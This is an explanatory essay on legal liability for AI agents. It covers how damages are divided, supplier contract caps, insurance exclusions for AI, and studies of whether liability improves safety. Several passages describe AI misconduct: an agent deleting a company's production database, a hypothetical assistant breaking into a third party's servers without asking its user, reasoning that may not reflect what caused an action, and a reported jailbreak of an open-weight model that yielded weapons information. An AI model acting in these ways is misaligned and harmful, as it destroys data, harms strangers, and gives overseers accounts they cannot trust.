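Developers of open-weight models cannot build the expected cost of harm into the price, because the download is free. The Future of Life Institute would still make them strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of a model for five years after release. This would probably end open release for some models. Supporters could reply that publication should be costly when the danger is real, because the decision to publish is the developer's last chance to prevent the harm.

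葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen cyber defence and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that such models help defenders more than attackers. If the companies are right, strict liability would make developers pay for harm from attacks that use their models without compensating them for the defensive benefits. One compromise would be to apply strict liability only to models that could cause a catastrophe, and to hold developers of other models liable only for negligence.

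The rule would also be difficult to enforce abroad. 葉 describes how a British security firm, Mindgard, bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and obtained dangerous information about weapons and attacks. A victim in Ohio could sue Moonshot but might never collect. If only American developers faced strict liability in practice, some deployers would switch to foreign models that cost less because victims could not collect from their developers. The AI LEAD Act's approach would reduce that advantage because it can make a deployer pay when the developer is out of reach.

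## Dividing the damages, and passing them on by contract and insurance

Before a court can divide the damages, the claimant usually has to prove whose part of the agent failed. If several firms are responsible, the court has to give each a share. Contracts between the firms may then move those shares, and an insurer may pay a firm's share or refuse to, so the firm that a court holds liable does not always bear the loss.

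### Evidence of what went wrong

Several firms may hold records of an agent's failure. The tool provider can show which command it received and with which credential. The agent builder may have the prompts, the tool calls and any approvals, and the model developer knows which version of the model was running. In the PocketOS incident, Railway's record shows the deletion command. Only Cursor's or PocketOS's records would show whether someone had let the agent run commands without approval, which matters a great deal under Cursor's contract.

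None of these records shows why the model chose the command. Because an agent's written reasoning may not match what produced the action, IMDA suggests that proof may require mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a model. An outside expert can't do this without the model's weights, so it is easier with an open-weight model than with one whose weights the developer keeps private.

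Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that such reasoning is much more informative when the model cannot solve the task without it. An expert can also test the reason an agent gave. Alice's assistant wrote that it had not asked her before breaking into Z's servers because she was asleep. If it nearly always asks in test runs where she is awake, that explanation becomes more believable.

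A court can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself when there is no direct proof of it. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not show what the staff had done wrong, but barrels rarely fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless, so the flour dealer had to explain the accident.

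Traditionally, the defendant must also have controlled whatever caused the harm. That condition suits the self-driving car that Anat Lior described to Axios, but not an agent that one firm trained, another built and a third connected to its data. California's Supreme Court relaxed the condition in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, so the court required all of them to explain what they had done.

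A car rental firm could ask a court to treat Anysphere, Railway and PocketOS in the same way, because only they hold the evidence. But the doctors and nurses in *Ybarra* had all taken responsibility for the patient, and courts have seldom extended the rule to defendants who had no such responsibility for the victim. Even if a court accepted the inference, it would not help a jury decide whether Anysphere deserved 20% or 70% of the blame.

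### When several firms' agents act together

Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce its storage costs. The agent asks a second firm's agent for a list of storage volumes with no traffic in the past day, then tells a third firm's agent to delete the "unused" volumes on the list. One of them holds the payroll records, which the company opens once a month. The second agent's list was accurate, and the third agent did what it was told. The first agent made the mistake by describing volumes with no traffic in the past day as "unused", but nobody could prove this without a record of the messages.

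Srinivasan points out that product liability law is hard to apply to such a combination, because its rules on components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Here the coordinating agent chose them while working, so its developer may never have heard of the other two firms. Victims of similar failures in automated trading and decentralised finance have struggled to work out afterwards which system was responsible.

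The mandatory handover records that Srinivasan proposes would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity so that the agent named in a record could be traced to a company. Much of the technology exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published a common format for recording agents' actions, and NIST, the American standards agency, began work on agent identity in February 2026. But no law yet requires firms to use these tools.

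A legal duty to keep logs seems necessary, because a firm that keeps good logs may be creating evidence against itself. The logs would contain customers' private data and business secrets, so the law would have to limit who could read them and how long firms kept them. In the storage example, the logs would point to the coordinating agent's developer, but they would not show whether the fault lay in that agent's instructions or in the underlying model.

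### Dividing $1,000,000

Suppose a court awards a victim $1,000,000 and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the model developer, 30% to the agent builder and 20% to the deployer. The deployer is insolvent and uninsured, so it cannot pay its $200,000 share. Under several-only liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the victim receives $800,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer and builder must also cover the deployer's $200,000, and contribution rules determine how much of it each one bears.

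| Rule | Victim receives | Developer bears | Builder bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only liability | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided between the solvent firms | $1,000,000 | $625,000 | $375,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share left with the payer, developer pays the victim | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share left with the payer, builder pays the victim | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

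The second row divides the missing $200,000 in the ratio of the firms' own shares, five to three. This is fairer than the results in the last two rows, which depend on which firm the victim happened to pursue.

English law generally makes firms jointly and severally liable for the same damage, and a court then divides the loss between them as it thinks just. The rules vary among American states. Florida mostly uses several-only liability, while California uses joint and several liability for economic losses but not for pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant generally has to pay the other defendants' shares only if it is more than 50% responsible. The developer in this example, at 50%, would owe $500,000 there, but if the jury had assigned it 51%, it could have had to pay the whole $1,000,000.

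Joint and several liability gives suppliers a reason to care who uses their agents. If the chance of such a judgment is 1% a year, the deployer's missing share costs the developer an average of $1,250 a year and the builder $750. They could avoid this expense by refusing customers without insurance. Under several-only liability they would have no such reason, and the victim, who never chose the deployer, would bear the risk that the deployer could not pay. The main objection is that joint and several liability can make a firm with 5% of the blame pay for nearly everything, which encourages claimants to look for a rich defendant with a slight connection to the accident.

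Settlements complicate the division. Suppose a builder responsible for 30% of $1 million in damages settles early for $100,000, which is $200,000 less than its share. Some states subtract the amount paid from the judgment, so the victim can still claim $900,000 and the developer covers the shortfall. Others subtract the builder's full share, which leaves the victim with a claim for $700,000 and a $200,000 loss. A victim who can't yet prove what went wrong inside the model will have difficulty judging whether a settlement offer is fair.

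### Making one firm pay first

A victim could wait years while three companies argue about training data and approval steps. IMDA's working group therefore considered making a defined group of firms strictly liable, with one of them paying the victim and then recovering money from the others. Britain gives car insurers this role for self-driving cars. The working group suggested choosing the payer by its financial strength or its closeness to the harm, but accepted that choosing a payer for every kind of agent would be complicated.

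Those two criteria often point to different firms. The deployer is usually the easiest for a victim to identify, but it may be small. A model developer can usually pay, but it may know nothing about the job the agent was doing. For an agent sold as a finished product, the builder is a reasonable compromise, although many builders are young companies with few assets.

Paying first is expensive even for a firm that eventually gets its money back. If the builder pays the $1,000,000 and waits three years for the developer's $500,000, financing that sum at 8% simple interest costs $120,000, which the builder bears unless the court awards interest. The builder may also be unable to recover the deployer's share. A pay-first rule would therefore need compulsory insurance or a backup fund, and a cheap way to settle the firms' shares.

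Some members of the group worried about open-ended liability and discussed capping the amount, covering only consumer products, or allowing claims only from people one or two steps away from the agent. The last limit would probably still let Z, whose servers Alice's assistant entered, make a claim, but it might exclude the people who lost money after their documents leaked.

Haykel presents no-fault funds as a way to compensate victims quickly without deciding who was at fault, so nobody would have to divide the damages first. The American programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose, is an example. But a flat tax on agents would cost careful and careless firms the same, so the fund would need to charge firms more if their agents cause more claims. Someone would have to trace the failures to set those charges, but victims could be paid before that was done.

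### What suppliers promise, and what they exclude

The companies behind agents have already divided much of the loss in their standard contracts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its models, including agent builders. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* covers business customers of Cursor, which the company renamed Grok Build in late 2026. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's main business terms follows a similar pattern.

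| Contract | Most the supplier will pay | Losses it excludes | What the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees for the past 12 months | Indirect losses, including lost data, profits and business | Outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to forbidden uses |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Fees for the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions | Outsiders' claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
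| Anysphere, business | Fees for the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Indirect losses, and all lost data, revenue and profits | Outsiders' claims that the customer's data infringes their rights, or over use that breaks the agreement |

The caps do not apply to indemnities. All three suppliers promise to indemnify customers, but only against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. A supplier will usually defend a customer whose agent copies protected code, but it makes no such promise to a customer whose agent wipes a hospital's appointment system.

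Terms for individuals are harsher. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for every action Claude takes on their behalf. Anthropic excludes even direct losses as far as the law allows, and caps any remaining liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is more. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. Users must also cover Anthropic's losses from any claim related to their use of the service. According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, the individual terms also govern Claude Code on individual plans, so a freelance programmer paying a small monthly fee could take on this risk by using it for a client's work.

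Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which cover individuals and companies without a master agreement, set the same cap of six months' fees or $100. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its agents do and for the payments they make. The terms also require users to supervise each task according to its possible consequences.

If Anysphere's current business terms had covered PocketOS, PocketOS's best argument would be that the software failed to work substantially as documented, as Anysphere promises it will. The documentation Crane quoted described guardrails against destructive commands. But Anysphere excludes lost data and revenue, even when its own gross negligence caused the loss, and makes customers responsible for backups. If PocketOS had switched on automatic execution, it would also have accepted the risk of data loss. The cap would apply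 to any remaining losses, such as the cost of repair work, so a customer paying $200 a month could claim no more than $2,400 unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It would also have to sue in Texas.

These limits protect Anysphere and its affiliates, including SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. The disclaimer of warranties also mentions outside suppliers of AI models, but the liability cap does not. If Cursor was running on Claude, PocketOS could therefore sue Anthropic in tort without being subject to Anysphere's cap, though it would still have to overcome the rules on pure economic loss.

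### How contracts change who pays

A cap in a supplier's contract does not reduce what a victim outside the contract can claim, but it can change which firm finally pays. In the $1,000,000 example, suppose the builder bought the model on terms like Anthropic's and paid $60,000 in fees over the past year. The victim collects the whole judgment from the builder. Under the law of contribution, the builder could recover $625,000 from the developer. If the cap covers that claim, the builder recovers only $60,000 and bears $940,000, although the court found it only 30% responsible.

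The victim might instead collect from the developer. The cap limits both parties' liability, so it would also restrict an ordinary claim by the developer against the builder, but the builder's indemnity has no cap. Because almost everything an agent does begins with an input, the developer could argue that the victim's claim was "related to" the builder's inputs. If that argument succeeded, the builder would owe the developer the whole $1,000,000. OpenAI's wording is clearer because it covers claims related to the customer's applications, which would probably include an agent built on OpenAI's model.

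Either way, the firm the court found most responsible would have little reason to change its behaviour. If the developer could lose only the capped $60,000, its $1,500 precaution would lower the chance of a loss by 0.4 percentage points and so save it $240 a year on average. Direct claims by third parties preserve more of the developer's incentive to take precautions, as long as it cannot pass those claims on.

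Suppliers can reasonably defend caps on their liability for customers' own losses. A developer that earns $60,000 from a customer doesn't know whether the agent will draft newsletters or run a warehouse. The customer knows what its data is worth and can keep backups, and unlimited liability would raise the price for everyone. The defence is much weaker for harm to strangers, because they received no discount in return for the risk.

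Customers with bargaining power can get better terms, such as a higher liability cap for data breaches. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agent buys goods all week before anyone reviews the purchases. The company could negotiate a right to cancel them within the week. A small business that accepts standard terms online can rarely negotiate such terms.

### Laws that limit these terms

Anthropic's business terms choose California law for American customers. California does not let a company contract out of responsibility for fraud or wilful injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to clauses that only cap damages. California courts also generally refuse to enforce releases from liability for gross negligence. These rules would rarely help a business harmed by its supplier's ordinary negligence.

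Courts read indemnities more strictly when a firm tries to recover the cost of its own negligence. In Texas, whose law governs Anysphere's agreement, the contract must state expressly that it covers the firm's own negligence. California courts usually require clear wording before a firm can pass on the cost of its active negligence. Anthropic's indemnity does not mention negligence, so a builder would have a good argument against paying for a developer's careless training.

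The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which Singapore also adopted, goes further. A business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. A court can consider the parties' bargaining power and whether the supplier could have insured. A $2,400 cap on liability for losing a company's database might fail this test if the customer had no real choice, though a judge would also consider why the customer had no backup. A business that has agreed to Californian or Texan law may be unable to rely on the Act.

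Consumers usually have more protection. British and EU law make unfair terms in consumer contracts unenforceable, and Singapore has a statute on unfair practices towards consumers. But someone who loses $300 through an agent's mistake is unlikely to go to court over a contract term. IMDA suggests studying simpler ways to resolve such disputes, which might help these users more than another limit on disclaimers.

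If legislators adopt a pay-first rule, they will have to decide whether contracts can override the payer's right to recover. If contracts can, developers will have a strong incentive to cap their liability, and the firm that pays first will often bear the final loss.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

A company's ordinary insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Many policies don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover the harm it causes. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, the policy that covers injury and property damage to others. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, damage, libel and similar harms arising from generative AI. It would very probably apply to an agent built on a language model.

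American courts often interpret "arising from" broadly in insurance policies, so an exclusion might bar more claims than a customer expects. If a construction foreman used a chatbot to calculate the load on scaffolding and the scaffolding collapsed, the insurer could argue that the injuries arose from generative AI.

General liability insurance would not have covered the losses of PocketOS's customers, because the standard wording does not count electronic data as tangible property. Agents' mistakes more often cause losses covered by cyber insurance or by errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a firm's faulty work costs its clients money. But W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for errors and omissions policies that would remove cover for claims involving almost any use of AI by anyone.

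Contracts can also leave a firm without insurance cover. Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that a firm has only because of a contract, so if a builder agrees to indemnify a model developer, the builder's insurer may not pay. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue others, but it is bound by the limits in the customer's contracts. If a deployer can claim at most $2,400 from Anysphere, the deployer's insurer can recover no more than that. The insurer will then charge the deployer for risks that Anysphere is better able to reduce.

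### Policies for agents, and compulsory cover

Specialist policies fill part of the gap. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. That policy would suit a system that deteriorates, but it might not cover an agent that always had a one in 10,000 chance of deleting a database and eventually did so.

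The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard for agents. It has agents tested for problems such as data leaks, invented facts and harmful use of tools, and those that meet the standard can qualify for cover. This gives builders a reason to fix what the tests find. The company also earns money by attracting firms to its standard, which could tempt it to make the tests easy, though large claims would eventually hurt its business if it did.

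Voluntary insurance will not reach the deployers that most need it, because a firm with few assets has little to protect and so little reason to buy cover. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. In the $1,000,000 example, a $200,000 policy would cover the missing share. Gabriel Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models.

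*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a system based on American nuclear law. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and exclusively liable for critical incidents, up to a limit, and would have to insure against that liability. Under the nuclear system, each large American reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. Exclusive liability would spare victims from having to find the right defendant, but it would remove the deployer's liability even when the deployer had been careless.

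Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it. If they refuse to cover AI, or charge far more than the expected loss, because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, a duty to insure will keep small firms out of the market. Legislators could begin by requiring a low minimum of cover, or have the state cover losses above a certain amount, as several countries do for terrorism.

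### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can weaken the incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the harm. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers often more than make up for this by acting as private regulators. They can charge risky customers more, leave them to pay part of each loss, refuse cover or insist on particular precautions. Because insurers see claims from many firms, they can also learn which precautions work. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results.

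Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers do this much less than such accounts suggest. Finding out which precautions work is expensive, and competitors can copy the findings. Suppose an insurer spends $500,000 to discover that a type of model testing saves each of its 1,000 customers $4,000 a year in expected losses. The discovery is worth $4 million a year, but if competitors learn of it and immediately cut their premiums, the insurer may never recover the $500,000. It can protect itself more cheaply by raising premiums, limiting what it pays or excluding the risk.

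The exclusions of 2026 fit Abraham and Schwarcz's account, since insurers faced a risk they could not measure and many avoided it. AIUC's tests fit Ben-Shahar and Logue's account, though the company has to show that agents that pass cause fewer losses. Cyber insurance gives some support to both accounts. For years insurers asked customers little about their security, but after heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many began to require a second login step besides a password.

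Insurers that cover AI agents will probably have most influence over precautions that are easy to check, such as separate credentials for live data, backups with another host and approval before deletions. They will find it much harder to judge how well a developer trained its model. A deployer's insurer usually has no right to see the developer's test records, but the developer's insurer could demand them before issuing a policy.

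## What studies show about liability and safety

Earlier sections assumed that people and firms take more care when they expect to pay for harm. Economists have tested this assumption by studying pilots, drivers, manufacturers and doctors, with mixed results. AI agents are too new for similar studies.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Cessna, Beech and Piper began making small aircraft around 1930, and owners could sue them over planes that were decades old. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most claims against makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft was 18 years old.

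The law made an unusually good test because a maker cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago. If accidents fell once planes reached that age, owners and pilots must have changed their behaviour. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, allowing for each aircraft's age, model, year of manufacture and approved uses.

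| What they measured | Change after owners lost the right to sue |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident in a year | Down 11%, from about 0.74% |
| Share of aircraft still flying | Down about 5% |
| Hours flown at night | Down 67%, from a low level |
| Total hours flown | Down, but perhaps by chance |
| Inspection within the past year | Up 14.5% |

The inspection figure comes only from accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather. Planes in other accidents may be worse maintained than most, so Helland and Tabarrok treated planes caught in bad weather as closer to a random sample.

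The main result held up under several checks. Aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed showed almost the same fall in accidents. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987, the fall disappeared. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives the published paper's estimate as 13.6%.

It is less clear how many lives the change saved. The 2008 version found a drop only in minor accidents, and Helland and Tabarrok distrusted the estimate because it was so large, at nearly 100%. According to Tabarrok's post, the published version also found fewer major accidents, but only among those that did not involve mechanical failure.

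The study supports the earlier argument that a deployer will take less care if a supplier covers all the deployer's losses. PocketOS, like a pilot, controlled some of the risk. But the study does not justify denying compensation to strangers, because the 1994 law let people who were not aboard the aircraft still sue. It also cannot show whether the threat of lawsuits had led manufacturers to design safer planes.

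Liability can also affect safety by raising prices. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they say cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that this raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. If sales also fell for other reasons, liability caused less of the increase in the accident rate. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose home-built planes, which crash more often. Similarly, a business that could not afford a well-tested agent might build its own from an open-weight model.

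### Drivers and their insurers

Under no-fault car insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash. American no-fault states also limit lawsuits over less serious injuries, so careless drivers face fewer claims.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%. A rise of that size nationwide would mean at least 2,400 extra deaths a year. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, so to separate the two effects they compared no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but ordinary liability.

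The estimate was smaller, and could have been due to chance, when the analysis covered only the few years around each change in the law. Earlier studies had variously found that no-fault insurance increased deaths, reduced them or made no difference.

Cohen and Dehejia found mixed evidence on whether compulsory car insurance increases traffic deaths. It reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. They estimated that each one-point fall raised deaths by about 2%, because newly insured drivers had less to lose from an accident. Compulsory insurance should therefore have raised deaths by almost 5%, but when they measured its effect on deaths directly, they found no consistent change. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law.

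The direct comparison matters more to a legislator, and it does not show that compulsory insurance increased deaths. But *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, finds higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover. Both studies measured deaths but not how much compensation victims received, though compensating victims is the main purpose of compulsory insurance.

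A law requiring agent deployers to buy insurance could also make them less careful, which is another reason for insurers to charge lower premiums to those who take precautions.

### Manufacturers and their suppliers

*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi 2012) describes research by Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore on whether liability discouraged innovation at large American firms in the 1980s. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more spending on research and development, but at very high levels they went with less. Viscusi and Moore estimated that the average level of liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%.

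Viscusi concedes that it is hard to establish whether liability costs lead to innovation, innovation leads to liability costs, or both, since industries with rapid technological change have more of the latter. Research spending is also a poor measure of safety, since a firm may spend the money making its product faster or cheaper.

A study of medical implants shows how liability can harm innovation. In the 1980s, Vitek led the American market for artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and received a few thousand dollars in total revenue from the material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

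DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Many that stayed demanded that implant makers indemnify them and prove they could pay. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which had caused most of the lawsuits. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers.

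In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not estimate how many injuries patients avoided because there were fewer new implants.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could face the same problem, because many firms that build on it are small and the harm is hard to predict. Like DuPont, model developers are large suppliers of a general-purpose input. If an agent builder goes bankrupt, its victims may sue the developer instead, and the developer may stop selling to hospitals or other risky customers. But a developer can often improve its model, while DuPont could do little to make a jaw joint safer. A developer also earns much more from agents than DuPont earned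 from implants, so it has more reason to stay in the market.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading medical device firms by Galasso and Luo, found a smaller effect. Firms introduced fewer new products in the categories that attracted lawsuits, whether or not they had been sued themselves. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not slow their patenting.

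There is little evidence that liability makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2009) conclude that research has not found a significant improvement. This is notable because Shavell's theory, which earlier sections used, predicts one. They suggest that firms already have reason to make products safe, because they lose sales when they injure customers and because regulators often set safety rules. But buyers have less reason to avoid a product that harms only strangers, and regulators have set few safety rules for agents.

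Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that non-traffic accidental deaths fell in states that limited certain lawsuits and damages. They estimated that these reforms prevented 24,000 deaths between 1981 and 2000. Viscusi concludes that less liability makes people safer. The comparison of states is limited evidence for that conclusion, because the deaths include many accidents in which no company could have been liable, and states that passed reforms may have differed in other ways.

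### Doctors

Researchers have studied liability most in medical malpractice. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between doctors' liability risk and the quality of care. The review found no evidence that greater liability risk reduced avoidable hospital admissions or readmissions. Of 12 studies of other measures, such as patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses.

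*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warns that the review may understate the effect because it combined major and minor legal changes with different measures of risk, such as insurance premiums. The editorial adds that doctors often misunderstand the law and do not respond to real differences in their liability. Most American doctors also pay premiums based more on their specialty and location than on their own record, so a careful doctor saves little.

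Military hospitals provide a stronger test, because active-duty patients treated there cannot sue for malpractice, while their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference and the closure of some base hospitals, which forced patients to go elsewhere. They estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of the extra care doctors provide for fear of lawsuits is wasted. An agent that asks for approval before every harmless step would be similarly wasteful.

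The content of the legal standard may matter more for safety than the size of the damages. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied hospital records from states that had changed their malpractice laws. They found some evidence that care improved when the law began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse when states capped damages for pain and suffering.

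### AI companies after lawsuits

No published study appears to have measured how liability affects what AI developers spend on safety. Developers rarely publish comparable figures for that spending, and few lawsuits have reached a verdict. The available evidence is mostly a record of companies changing their products after someone sued them.

Character.AI is the clearest example. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over her son's death, and it announced new protections for teenagers at about the same time. A year later, it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. By then other families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change. The lawsuits may well have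 contributed, but nobody can tell how much.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, but at least some of its safety work began before the case. About three weeks before the lawsuit, it had announced break reminders and work on recognising users in distress.

Companies also make changes when nobody has sued. Railway, for example, quickly changed its API after the PocketOS incident. It may have wanted to reassure customers, avoid a lawsuit, or both. Liability should work partly by making firms act before they are sued, so its effect is hard to see in any single case.

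Researchers could learn more by comparing many firms. EU countries are bringing in the new product liability directive at different times, but comparing countries may reveal little about its effect on developers. A developer usually sells the same model throughout Europe, so it would probably make any safety improvement everywhere at once. Deployers would be easier to study. If agent builders shared their records, researchers could compare how often businesses let agents act without approval before and after a change in the law.

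### Applying the findings to agents

The aircraft study applies best to precautions that deployers control, such as backups, permissions and the choice of tasks. It applies less well to model developers, because they can update a hosted model at any time, while aircraft makers could not change planes they had already sold. If the law removes the developer's liability, the developer may do less to improve the hosted model. An open-weight model is more like an old plane, because the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

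Pilots and drivers risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to be careful whatever the law says. Managers at an AI company face no physical danger when its agent deletes a stranger's records. Liability could therefore have a larger effect on AI companies than on pilots.

The malpractice research suggests that a vague threat of lawsuits may do little to improve safety. Courts and legislators would probably achieve more by setting specific standards that firms can understand and outsiders can check, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes live data. Such standards are much harder to write for model training. If no such standard exists, higher damages might make a developer more cautious about which customers it serves without making the model safer.

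In the implant study, the trouble began when the manufacturer could not pay. Requiring agent builders to carry insurance could make victims less likely to seek compensation from a supplier that was not at fault. A broad exemption like the one Congress gave material suppliers in 1998 would suit a company that only rents out computing power, but it would suit a model developer poorly, because the fault may lie in the model itself.
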